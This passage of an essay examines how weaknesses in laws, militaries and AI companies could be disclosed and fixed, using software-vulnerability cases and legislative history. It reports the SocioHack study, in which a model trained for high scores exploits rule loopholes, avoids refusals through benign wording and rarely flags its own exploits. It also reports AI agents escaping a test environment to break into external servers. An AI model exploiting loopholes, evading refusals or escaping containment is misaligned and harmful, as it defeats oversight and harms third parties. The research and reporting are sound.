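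A model received the original law and the altered one, with instructions to look for critical failures as if reviewing the law for the office that drafts Australia's legislation. It had to explain the error and why it mattered. Another AI model then compared this explanation with the lawyer's. Lawyers also graded 25 of the answers, and the AI grader agreed with them on all 25.

The best score was 10%, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 13.5 percentage points. OpenAI's o3 scored 6.7%, and four other models scored between 1.9% and 5.2%. The intervals all overlap, so the test cannot reliably rank the models, although Sadler and Sherburn say it can distinguish between them. They also say the models did much worse than legal experts would, but they report no scores for people. The lawyers had shortened the laws to fit what a model could read at once,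 which probably made the flaws easier to find. But each puzzle had only one accepted answer, so a model that noticed a different flaw got no credit.

The 10% figure is out of date, because all six models date from April and May 2025, but there is no good replacement for it. Nobody seems to have published scores for newer models, and related tests give mixed results. Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* counts an answer as correct only if it satisfies every item on a grading list, and the leading models, including versions of Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.1, score about 55%. But a model can be good at finding the law without noticing what is missing from it. *OpenExempt* (2026) tested 13 models on problems in US bankruptcy law and found that their performance dropped sharply on longer chains of reasoning and when the problem contained obfuscating statements. Tracing a flaw through several statutes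 involves long chains of this kind. Finck (2026), in *The Measurement Gap in the Automation of EU Law*, argues that no existing benchmark can test doctrinal reasoning, the work of interpreting law.

### Rediscovering old loopholes

More recent evidence comes from SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems built by Liu and colleagues. Earlier researchers had found loopholes in tax law and other fields by prompting models carefully. Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether a model would find loopholes without being told to look.

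Thirty-two of the systems are historical. Liu and colleagues took real rules that regulators or others had later amended to close loopholes, such as US rules on share trading by company insiders, then removed the amendments and used them as the answer key. For another 20 systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote rules around common types of loophole, and people checked the results. GPT-5.1 then rewrote those 20 in invented settings, such as a magical academy, so that a model could not succeed merely by recognising a real institution.

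In each system a model gets a role, a set of rules and a scoring scheme. It might be a traveller who earns points for reaching a destination cheaply. The main experiments used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, and ran for ten rounds:

1. The model writes six plans in ordinary language.
2. A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, works out which actions each plan involves, simulates the consequences and calculates a score.
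3. A plan that breaks a current patch earns no reward. A valid plan earns half a point, or a full point if it beats the best score so far, plus up to one more point for how it ranks in the group.
4. Training adjusts the first model so that plans like the most rewarded ones become more likely.
5. The system turns each successful loophole into a patch, which applies from the next round on.

On the historical systems, the trained model rediscovered loopholes corresponding to 61% of the real amendments (its recall). Of the strategies it found, 91% matched at least one amendment (its precision).

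The model had much of this ability before training. When Liu and colleagues drew 60 plans from the untrained model, recall was 54% and precision 84%. The model had probably read about some of the loopholes, since all of them were publicly documented. In the airline system, a single plan matched nine of the ten amendments. It reads like advice from a travel forum, including a tip to book in a private browser window. The plan's breadth may also have increased its matches, because Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their AI judge can give broad plans too much credit.

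Memory does not fully explain the results, because some of what the model learned from the historical systems carried over to unfamiliar rules. In the invented settings, recall was 61% for the untrained model and 52% for one trained directly on those settings. The best version trained on the historical systems beat the directly trained one by more than 15 percentage points. Four other downloadable models scored between 46% and 52% on the historical systems. Liu and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models, which might do better.

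The 91% precision is the share of strategies that matched an answer key. Someone reporting a new weakness has no key, so the figure does not mean that an institution would find nine in ten such reports valid. A new loophole would lower the figure because it would match nothing in the key. After removing near-duplicates, Liu and colleagues found that about 13% of the historical strategies matched no amendment. Some of these may be real discoveries, while others are mistakes. The researchers describe the output as hypotheses for human experts to verify.

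The experts may not agree either. To check the AI judge, two people looked at 100 pairs of a strategy and an amendment, and decided whether each strategy used the loophole that its amendment closed. They disagreed on 17 pairs, which a third person settled. The AI judge matched the final answers on 93. People would probably disagree more often about a weakness that no amendment had yet identified.

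### Refusals depend on wording

AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, but this training may do little to limit who can use them to search for loopholes. Liu and colleagues found that models often refused a blunt instruction to hack a system and find a loophole, but almost never refused when asked to get a high score under the rules, even though the resulting plans exploited loopholes. Models also refused the blunt request much more often for the realistic made-up systems than for their fictional counterparts with the same loopholes. When the researchers asked the trained model to review its own strategies, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative.

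These refusals can hinder disclosure without stopping abuse. An honest finder is likely to say that she is looking for loopholes, so the model may refuse to help her, while someone who means to exploit a loophole may avoid a refusal by describing the job as optimization.

### A hundred rounds of patching

To see how patching works over a longer period, Liu and colleagues ran five of the historical systems for 100 rounds.

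| Rule system | Loopholes found | Patches at the end | Round of best score | Pass rate in last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| NBA (basketball) salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

New loopholes kept appearing throughout, although most systems reached their best score well before the end. Liu and colleagues blame the patches, which an AI model wrote. Many banned the visible form of a trick but not the mechanism behind it, so later plans did much the same thing in language that sounded more compliant. In a separate experiment with penalties at 20 times their original size, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still recovered most of the historical ones.

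The table can also be read more optimistically. In four of the five systems, no plan passed in the last round, so the accumulated patches had apparently become hard to get around. The experiment does not show whether the loopholes were running out, or how many patches a competent legislature would need if it repaired the mechanism the first time.

It is also unclear how much of this applies to constitutions. SocioHack covers areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration, but none of the systems Liu and colleagues describe is a constitution or a military chain of command. The simulation needs a score, and a traveller's savings are much easier to measure than a leader's power. The answer key also includes only loopholes that somebody noticed and closed. It would omit any that survived because they benefited the people able to close them, and those may be the most useful for seizing power.

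Liu and colleagues suggest testing rules before they take effect, which avoids much of the disclosure problem. If a drafter finds a gap in a bill, nobody can exploit it yet, so there is no need for an embargo. This would help with a new emergency law but not with one that has been in force for decades.

An institutional weakness can also lie in a sequence of permitted moves, which a finder could not report by pointing to a faulty clause. *LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) simulates lawsuits in which each side chooses from 13 moves, such as requesting documents or offering to settle, and an artificial judge rules according to set probabilities. In one example, a side runs up the opponent's costs by repeatedly requesting documents and making settlement offers in between. The simulation is weak evidence that AI can discover such sequences, because the highest scores for exploitative behaviour came from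 a hand-written strategy that learned nothing, and Badhe did not compare the results with real court data.

### Checking a report that an AI wrote

An institution that invited reports would probably receive many written by AI, as open-source maintainers already do, and legal AI still makes things up. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an evaluation in which commercial legal research tools produced false or unsupported material (hallucinations) on 17% to 33% of queries. It also cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The rate of hallucinated citations did not consistently fall across eight generations of ChatGPT models.

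Anyone can quickly expose an invented citation by looking it up, but refuting a bad argument built from real provisions takes longer and requires a lawyer. A ministry would have to pay someone to read each report, and two lawyers might still disagree.

A finder can reduce that work by attaching the evidence that comes closest to Cameron's register search. For a conflict between rules, this may be an official record showing that both rules apply to the same person. For a textual gap, the finder can give the exact provisions, the court rulings that bear on them and the opinions of lawyers who independently reached the same conclusion. For concentrated command, the finder can list who has to approve an order, and an exercise might give some idea of who would refuse it. For a norm, the finder can show that no written rule would stop someone from breaking it, but the owner can always reply that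 nobody would break it.

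## Who would receive the report?

The curl flaw had one obvious owner, but other software flaws have dozens of owners or none. Those flaws are a better guide to what someone who found a weakness in a constitution or an army would face. The usual approach is multi-party disclosure, in which the finder or a coordinator privately tells everyone who has to act and tries to get them to release their fixes together.

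### The DNS flaw of 2008

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky discovered a fast way to plant false addresses in the servers that do this that would let an attacker send people to a fake version of almost any website. The flaw was in the protocol, the shared rules that all DNS software follows, so many competing products had it. The Internet Engineering Task Force, the volunteer body that publishes the protocol, could revise the text but could not make anyone change their software.

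Kaminsky took the problem to Paul Vixie, whose organization maintained the most widely used DNS program. On 31 March sixteen people met at Microsoft's headquarters and settled on a mitigation. A DNS server recognises a genuine reply partly by a number it attached to its query, and there were only 65,536 possible numbers. The vendors agreed to make servers also vary the port, or numbered channel, they send each query from. An attacker then had to guess both values, which made forgery thousands of times harder. On 8 July the main vendors released patches together, without explaining exactly what the flaw was.

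The secret lasted another 13 days. Kaminsky had asked other researchers not to speculate publicly before his conference talk in August, but one of them posted a good guess on 21 July, and a security company that knew the details then published them by mistake. Attack code followed within days, when roughly half the servers checked with Kaminsky's online test were still vulnerable.

Even so, the vendors had kept quiet for more than three months and given the people who ran DNS servers almost two weeks to install the patch. It helped that a few vendors supplied most of the world's DNS software, and that each could patch its own product without the others' consent. Patched servers also still worked with unpatched ones, so no operator had to wait for the others. A legislator who wants to amend a constitution has neither advantage, because the amendment has no effect until enough other people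 agree to it.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies did not make clear whether they had found the same weaknesses. If they had, this was a case of rediscovery within months.

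The US government learned of the discovery first. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) then heard about it from the Americans through classified channels. The chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet company, said it was also briefed. The public found out on 2 December, when the US National Security Agency and two other agencies announced that American AI companies, which they did not name, had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The Financial Times named the companies the next day, and the joint statement confirmed its story, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

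Companies have not always told governments first about flaws that affect several vendors. In June 2017, Google told chip makers about Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in most modern processors. Intel told some large customers but not the US government, which learned of the flaws when they became public in January 2018. Intel later explained to Congress that it had seen no sign of anyone exploiting them.

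In the 2026 case, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Neither they nor the government named the affected algorithms. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that outsiders could not tell whether the findings break an algorithm or only weaken the assumptions behind it.

It is less clear who decided the timing. The companies wrote that they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". When journalists asked Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, why the details were still secret, he said that was a question for the NSA. The government apparently had a large say, but nothing public shows whether it could have overruled the companies. Nobody has announced a date for publishing the details, and if there were a deadline, no single party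 would be responsible for meeting it.

Officials also differed on how urgent the matter was:

- NSA and the two other agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but asked industry to upgrade quickly.
- On the same day, NSA separately told the operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, as Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported. These are newer algorithms that should withstand a future quantum computer, and the companies say they do not share the weaknesses.
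- The NCSC kept its existing timetable, under which the highest-priority British systems have until the end of 2030. Whitehouse added that the dates were not optional.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian cryptography standards in the US, told organizations on 3 December to speed up aggressively and promised an earlier date for retiring the older algorithms.

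Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that NIST gave no technical details and seemed to be discussing a different discovery. On 30 November Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards, after showing it to outside cryptographers and the US government. Within a week, the company had announced a weakness in current cryptography and a possible one in its replacement, but had published the details of only the second. Outside cryptographers judged the published work interesting but no threat to systems in use.

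In its guidance, the NSA told operators to remove several widely used algorithms that it does not approve for national security systems, but it did not say that anyone had broken them. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from this list which kind of encryption the hidden discovery affected, and according to Soghoian, Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him something similar. No official has confirmed this. As with the DNS patches, advice meant for defenders also gave everyone else a clue about the flaw.

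Investors reacted to the same limited information. Bitcoin relies on cryptography to establish who may spend each coin. Tangermann (2026), in *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse*, reported that its price fell by more than 10% on 3 December to under $51,000, the lowest since August 2024. Mawson (2026), in *Bitcoin buckles as AI rattles encryption*, reported an overnight fall of more than 16%. She also quotes the data firm Trading Economics, which attributed part of the decline to October's $6.3 billion theft from the exchange Binance, uncertainty about regulation and expectations of tighter monetary policy. The warning was probably the main trigger but may not explain the whole drop. Bitcoin has no vendor to issue a fix, and an analyst quoted by Tangermann thought the price had become a bet on whether Bitcoin's researchers would upgrade it in time.

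### Why migration and not a patch

Here a program can carry out its algorithm perfectly and still be weak, so its operator has to replace the algorithm rather than patch a mistake in the code. The operator first has to find every place that uses the algorithm. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that NSA told organizations to list their public-key algorithms, modernise the systems that manage their keys and digital certificates, and decide what to do about equipment that they cannot patch. The two ends of a connection also have to support the same new method. Where an upgrade has to wait, NSA suggested that larger versions of some established algorithms might do as a stopgap.

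In an earlier document, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, the NSA estimated that new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach every national security system. Ordinary users are better off, since many will get the change through automatic updates. Whitehouse estimated that about 70% of UK internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own migrations to take several years, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

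The work therefore falls to many owners. NIST can withdraw its approval of an algorithm, software vendors can add a new one, and each organization has to switch its own systems over. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* lists eight large technology companies that backed the government's call, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. The government acted mainly as a coordinator, though an unusual one, because NSA also breaks other countries' codes.

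A weak constitutional rule would raise some of the same problems. Other laws, court rulings and official practices depend on it, and somebody has to trace them all before replacing it. Cryptographers had a replacement ready, since NIST had published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, but few countries keep a tested substitute for their emergency powers.

### Who can change an institution's rules?

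A software vendor can receive a report, judge it, and write and release a fix. In most institutions, different bodies do these jobs, and the bodies most willing to read a report often have no power to act on it.

| Where the weakness is | Who can change it | Who can only advise | Channel that exists now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution | The legislature, often with voters or states | Law commissions, scholars | Petitions and letters to legislators |
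| Ordinary law | The legislature | Drafting offices, law commissions | Law commissions that take public suggestions |
| Military regulation | The office that issued it, or its superiors | Inspectors general, auditors | Suggestion forms, inspectors' hotlines |
| Military software | The programme office and its contractor | Testers, auditors | The Pentagon's disclosure programme, for public-facing systems |
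| AI company's internal rules | Executives and the board | Outside evaluators, staff | Internal channels for staff |
| AI company's charter | The board and shareholders together | Staff, outside lawyers | None designed for the purpose |

Courts and regulators do not fit neatly into the table. A court can change what a law means, and a regulator can sometimes force a company to change its rules, but both need legal grounds to intervene.

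### Constitutions

For the scholar who found that two emergency provisions free the executive from a check, the owner of the flaw depends on where the provisions are. If both are in ordinary statutes, the legislature can amend them in the usual way. If one is in the US constitution, an amendment normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. In Australia, a constitutional amendment needs a referendum majority nationally and in at least four of the six states. The UK parliament is about as close to a single owner as a democracy gets, because it can change any constitutional rule with an ordinary act.

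The lawyers who draft and maintain laws cannot close loopholes on their own. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel drafts the government's bills and maintains the official versions of acts. It can correct a misspelling or a wrong cross-reference without going back to parliament, but it cannot change the law's effect, as closing a loophole would. In the US, the duties of the House of Representatives' Office of the Law Revision Counsel include proposing corrections that remove ambiguities and contradictions from federal law. It sends them to a House committee, and Congress still has to pass them.

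Law commissions, the official bodies that recommend legal reforms, are the closest thing to an existing recipient for such reports. The 1965 act that created the Law Commission for England and Wales requires it to receive and consider proposals for reform. California's Law Revision Commission must consider suggestions from the public about "defects and anachronisms in the law", which would seem to include a gap in an emergency statute. But the California commission studies only topics that the legislature has approved, the Law Commission needs a minister's approval for its programme of work, and the Australian Law Reform Commission conducts inquiries that the attorney-general refers to it. Each can recommend changes but depends on politicians to adopt them.

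They also do most of their work in public. They consult widely, usually publish or summarise the responses, and explain in print what is wrong with the existing law. That is sensible when the problem is an unfair inheritance rule, but if it is a gap that would free a president from oversight, they would be publishing the weakness long before anyone can close it. A legislative committee can often hear evidence in private, and the scholar could write to its chair. But no major democracy appears to have a standing channel for confidential reports of constitutional weaknesses, with a promised reply and an agreed date for publication.

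Courts can sometimes close a gap by reading its words narrowly, but a suitable case may arrive only after somebody has used the gap.

The logician Kurt Gödel once tried to report a constitutional weakness to a judge, who had no power to amend the constitution. While preparing for his US citizenship hearing in 1947, Gödel concluded that the constitution would allow a dictatorship. His friend Oskar Morgenstern, who went with him, recalled that Gödel started to explain this at the hearing and that the judge quickly changed the subject. Nobody knows for certain which flaw Gödel had in mind.

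Some laws have a public body that watches for loopholes and gets them closed, as the UK tax authority does for tax law, but constitutional provisions seldom have one. No one is responsible for an unwritten norm until somebody turns it into a rule.

### Militaries

Weaknesses in armed forces seem likely to have clear owners, because somebody is in charge of everything, but an owner may lack the power to fix them. Each US Army regulation names a proponent, the office responsible for it, and invites readers to send that office suggested improvements on a standard form, DA Form 2028. Few institutions have anything so similar to a bug report. The form works when the proponent can fix the weakness by rewriting the regulation. It is much less useful if the weakness is that a president can give an order without anyone else's approval, because the proponent cannot limit the president. Only the president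 or Congress could try, and the report may be about the president.

People who do not trust the chain of command can report outside it. US law bars commanders from punishing service members for lawful communications with an inspector general or a member of Congress. An inspector general can investigate, recommend changes and tell Congress what happened, but cannot rewrite the rules. These offices look mainly for fraud, waste and abuse, so a command structure that is lawful today but might one day help a coup would be an unusual complaint to bring them. In Germany, any soldier may write directly to the Parliamentary Commissioner for the Armed Forces, who reports to parliament. The commissioner seems a more natural recipient for a worry about democratic control, but cannot give the army orders.

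The Pentagon already practises a form of CVD for software. In 2016 it opened a vulnerability disclosure programme through which outsiders can report flaws in its public websites, and in 2021 it widened the programme to all its publicly accessible information systems. The Department of Defense Cyber Crime Center checks the reports and passes the valid ones to whoever runs the affected system. It had processed more than 50,000 reports by March 2024. Finders who follow the policy get some assurance against legal action. In return, the original policy barred them from publishing details without the Pentagon's written permission, so the Pentagon didn't face the publication deadline that pushes commercial vendors to fix flaws. The programme also covers only technical flaws, so someone who found a gap in the rules on who may command a robot unit would have to report it elsewhere.

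Even a technical flaw with a known owner may go unfixed. In a 2018 review of the cybersecurity of US weapons, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described a test report on one weapon system. The office responsible for the system had fixed only one of the 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same flaws to take control of the system. Officials told GAO that they had identified a solution but that it had not been implemented, and they blamed the contractor.

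One test report cannot establish a repair rate for the whole Pentagon, but GAO's wider findings were not reassuring. Between 2012 and 2017, testers routinely found serious flaws in nearly all the weapon systems under development, and some officials dismissed the results as unrealistic. GAO published these findings without naming the systems, so Congress learned about the general problem without adversaries learning which weapons to attack. An unrepaired institutional weakness could reasonably be reported the same way, provided that describing the kind of weakness does not reveal enough to exploit it.

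When GAO reviewed the subject again in March 2021, it found that weapon programmes had better access to cybersecurity experts and were running more tests. But the contracts it examined for three of the five programmes had no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded them. Contractors have to deliver only what the contract requires. In such cases the Pentagon owns the weapon but the contractor controls much of the code, and the two may have to negotiate again to settle who fixes a flaw. The 2021 review did not update the earlier repair rate of one in 20.

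### AI companies

An AI company's executives can change most of its internal rules without outside approval. They decide who may alter a model's training data, how many people must approve a training run and who may use the strongest models. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a model only if these controls failed. The board can overrule or dismiss the executives. Changing the company's charter takes longer, because under the law of Delaware, where many US companies are registered, the board usually has to propose the amendment and the shareholders have to approve it.

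A board may be unable to enforce decisions it has the formal authority to make. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. That board would have been the right recipient for a report of a weakness involving the chief executive's powers, but it could not enforce its decision to remove him.

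Regulators can force some changes at AI companies. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained safety commitments from OpenAI before it reorganised in October 2025, because they had the power to challenge the reorganisation. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models that took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. Since November 2025, the European Union's AI Office has run an encrypted channel for reporting breaches of the EU's AI Act. But a gap in a company's governance may involve no breach or incident, which leaves a regulator little to act on.

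SB 53 also protects whistleblowing employees whose work concerns the most serious safety risks. It requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel, update them monthly on what the company is doing about a report, and inform the board of reports at least every quarter. In some ways this is better than what a finder of software flaws gets. But the law is mainly about catastrophic risk, which it defines by mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage from causes such as biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. A rule that lets one executive quietly change what a model is loyal to might not count as such a risk. An outside scholar who noticed the rule could not use the staff channel.

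Outside evaluators test models and sometimes examine a company's procedures. They can publish criticism as far as their access terms allow, but they cannot change anything themselves. They also depend on the company's staff to tell them where to look.

### The OpenAI dismissals

A dispute at OpenAI shows how uncertain that arrangement can be for staff. In July 2026 the company revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR released a detailed report in late August. In early October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

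An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), gives both sides. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him he was dismissed for the way he communicated with METR, but gave him no further details. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers warned that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals might discourage others from disagreeing openly, and urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

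OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes its statement that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say publicly what the three had shared or with whom, so it neither confirmed nor specifically rebutted Korbak's account of the link to METR.

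Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI may have regarded how Korbak shared information with METR as a breach of confidentiality, while he regarded the same messages as part of his safety work. Outsiders have not seen the messages, so they cannot tell whether he broke a reasonable rule or the rule was an excuse.

Uncertainty about what staff may share with an outside evaluator deters people who find weaknesses from reporting them. OpenAI had invited METR in, and by Korbak's account it dismissed an employee whose job included talking to METR over how he did so. SB 53 might not protect someone in that position, because it covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain colleagues, but does not list outside evaluators. A company that wants staff to report through an evaluator would need to write down in advance what they may share.

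### The closest thing to a vendor

Of the three kinds of institution, AI companies come closest to having a vendor. A few identifiable people can change the rules on who controls a model's training without an election, referendum or act of Congress. These companies also have security teams that already take reports from strangers, check them and get the flaws fixed. Militaries come second. Their written regulations have named owners, but those owners usually lack the authority to change the most dangerous concentrations of command. Constitutions come last, because amending one may require the agreement of millions of people.

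The companies mostly lack a designated place to send reports about their own governance. Their disclosure policies cover flaws in software or models, so a lawyer who noticed that a charter left one executive unchecked would have to write to the board without knowing whether anyone would respond. A company could fix that by adding governance to the scope of its existing policy and having independent directors receive the reports.

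## How long does an institutional fix take?

curl released a fix 30 days after Big Sleep reported its cookie flaw. An institution may need years, and somebody else may find the weakness in the meantime. In the United States, one well-documented weakness took more than three years to repair after a detailed public warning, and another is still open after several decades.

### The Electoral Count Act

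In the 1876 presidential election, several states sent Congress more than one set of electoral votes. Congress passed the Electoral Count Act in 1887 to settle any future disputes of this kind, but wrote it badly. The Dispatch singles out a phrase about votes that have "not been so regularly given", which might allow Congress to intervene over almost any irregularity. The act also let one representative and one senator force both houses to debate and vote on a state's result. As early as 1888, the political scientist John Burgess called part of it confused and almost unintelligible.

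Scholars kept criticising the Electoral Count Act, and one of them described the danger in detail before the 2020 election. In *Preparing for a Disputed Presidential Election*, published in August 2019, the election-law professor Edward Foley (2019) warned that ordinary vote counting could start a dispute. The ballots counted last tend to favour Democrats, so a Republican might lead a state on election night and fall behind days later. If Congress then received conflicting electoral votes from that state, neither the act nor the constitution would make clear which to count. Foley worked through the scenario for Pennsylvania and Arizona. In the worst case, the dispute would still be unresolved on inauguration day, 20 January 2021, and the military would not know who should get the nuclear codes. He asked Congress to amend the section of the act on counting votes.

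This was a good vulnerability report because Foley identified the flaw, the owner and the passage to change, 14 months before the election. If he had sent it privately with a 90-day deadline, the deadline would have passed on 29 November 2019 with the act unchanged. Others raised the alarm in 2020, but Congress still didn't change the act. One was the Transition Integrity Project, which had formed because it feared the Trump administration would disrupt the election or the handover. In *Preventing a Disrupted Presidential Election*, it advised people to expect Donald Trump to contest a defeat.

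After Trump lost, his supporters in seven states sent in their own electoral certificates. Trump pressed Vice President Mike Pence, who would preside over the count on 6 January 2021, not to count some states' votes. Pence refused, writing in a letter quoted by CBS News that no vice president had ever asserted such authority. A mob broke into the Capitol and interrupted the count. Members of Congress forced votes on objections to the electoral votes from Arizona and Pennsylvania, and both objections failed. No state government backed a rival set of votes, so the conflict Foley feared most did not arise.

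The repair came 23 months after the attempt and three years and four months after Foley's warning. Derek Muller, a law professor who testified to the Senate about the bill, traced its seven aims to proposals from early 2022, including a draft that senators released that February and a report by House committee staff. A Senate committee approved the bill by 14 votes to 1 on 27 September. By then it had 39 cosponsors, among them the Senate leaders of both parties, according to *Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022* (2022), a summary from Senator Susan Collins's office. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, records that Congress passed it on 23 December as part of a large spending bill.

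The *Electoral Count Reform Act* (2022) requires a fifth of each house to sign an objection and makes the vice president's role largely ceremonial. States must choose their electors on election day, with narrow exceptions.

The attempt seems to have prompted the reform. The Fulcrum (2024) describes the law as a response to the pressure on Pence. The timing is consistent with this, since sixteen months of warnings before January 2021 led to no reform and the proposals Muller cites all came afterwards. But the warnings probably made the drafting easier, because scholars had already identified where the act was vague.

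The parties' interests had also shifted. Pence was a Republican, but Kamala Harris, a Democrat, would preside over the next count, in January 2025, so Republicans had a reason to limit the vice president's role. No one objected when Harris presided over the count of her own defeat, so the new rules have not yet faced a real dispute. John Eastman, a lawyer who advised Trump, had claimed that the 1887 act was probably unconstitutional and that Pence could disregard it, and someone could make the same claim about the new law, even though it is clearer.

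### Replacing a House that cannot meet

Governors can fill most empty Senate seats by appointment, but the Constitution requires an election to fill a seat in the House of Representatives. The Congressional Research Service's *Continuity of Congressional Representation* (2024) counted 110 special elections to the House since September 2002, held an average of 136 days after the seat became vacant. An attack that killed or disabled a few hundred members could leave the House unable to function for months, which would also help anyone trying to take power. South Korea's lawmakers could vote down martial law in 2024 only because enough of them reached the chamber.

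Members of Congress have known about this weakness since the start of the Cold War. Between 1945 and 1963 they proposed more than 30 constitutional amendments to deal with it. The Senate passed three of them, by 70 votes to 1 in 1954, 76 to 3 in 1955 and 70 to 18 in 1960. The House did not act on the first two and cut the provisions on vacancies from the third.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 revived the question. In 2002, two Washington research institutes, the American Enterprise Institute and Brookings, set up the private Continuity of Government Commission. In *Preserving Our Institutions* (2003), the commission unanimously recommended an amendment to allow temporary replacements. Opponents disputed that the House had a flaw. The Roll Call opinion article *Continuity Proposal Nothing But a Threat To the Constitution* (2003) called the plan unnecessary and dangerous, and objected that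 nobody had ever entered the House by appointment. The House voted down such an amendment in 2004.

In 2005 Congress settled for two partial measures. A House rule allows a smaller quorum after a catastrophe, so the House can do business with fewer members present. A federal law requires states to hold special elections within 49 days if more than 100 House seats are empty.

Neither has been tested in a real emergency, but there are reasons to doubt both. Of the 110 special elections that the Congressional Research Service counted, only four took place within 49 days. In two of those, the departing member had given months of notice, and in a third, the state held the vote alongside a scheduled general election. GAO's *Elections* (2024) surveyed state election officials about the law, and 19 of the 33 who replied had not heard of it. Some officials thought they could meet the deadline.

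Critics of the quorum rule consider it unconstitutional because a small group of survivors could act as the whole House. If they are right, the mitigation has introduced a new weakness. There is still no good procedure for members who are alive but missing or too badly hurt to serve.

Little has happened since. Brian Baird, who began campaigning on the issue as a congressman in 2001, told a 2021 hearing that he had never worked on anything more important "with less success" (Roll Call, 2021). A House committee called for a joint committee on continuity (Roll Call, 2022), and the Bipartisan Policy Center, a research group, was still recommending one in 2026. On 2 July 2026, representatives William Timmons and Emanuel Cleaver introduced another amendment, under which each member would name at least five people who could temporarily fill the seat if the member died (PolicySoup, *H.J. Res. 199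 (119th) Bill Overview*, 2026). It went to the House Judiciary Committee.

In Roll Call's *'What happens if we do die?'* (2026), Molly Reynolds of Brookings attributes the delay to a lack of reward, since members would have to do difficult work and hope that nobody ever sees the benefit. The senior Democrat on the committee that oversees House administration told the same reporter that the problem was worth exploring but not among his priorities.

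### What happens to official recommendations

Both cases are famous because something went wrong or because reformers are still complaining. A gap that a committee closed in a few months would leave little trace, so a list of well-known cases makes institutions look slower than they are. Records from bodies that track all their recommendations give a fairer picture.

The Law Commission for England and Wales published 262 law reform reports between 1965 and March 2026. Its *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) counts 171 of them, or 65%, as implemented at least in part, including some where the work is still under way. Governments rejected 31 and have yet to respond to 19.

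The Law Commission doesn't give an average time, but its examples vary widely. The UK government's *Report on the implementation of Law Commission recommendations* describes one of the quickest, a March 2022 proposal to give electronic trade documents the same legal standing as paper ones, which Parliament had passed by July 2023. A 2016 recommendation to protect customers of Christmas savings clubs didn't take effect until January 2026.

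| Problem | Public report or warning | Repair in law | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic trade documents (UK) | March 2022 | July 2023 | 16 months |
| Ownership of digital assets (UK) | 2023 | December 2025 | About two and a half years |
| Electoral Count Act (US) | August 2019 (Foley) | December 2022 | Three years and four months |
| Christmas savings clubs (UK) | 2016 | January 2026 | More than nine years |
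| Mass vacancies in the House (US) | 2003 (commission) | Partial, 2005 | Still open after 23 years |

These times leave out the work that comes before a report. For example, the Law Commission published a consultation paper on compulsory purchase law in December 2024 and expects to report in the first half of 2027. Twelve bills have taken the Commission's quickest route through parliament since 2009. That route is open only to bills that all the main parties support in principle, so a bill to limit a prime minister's powers might not qualify.

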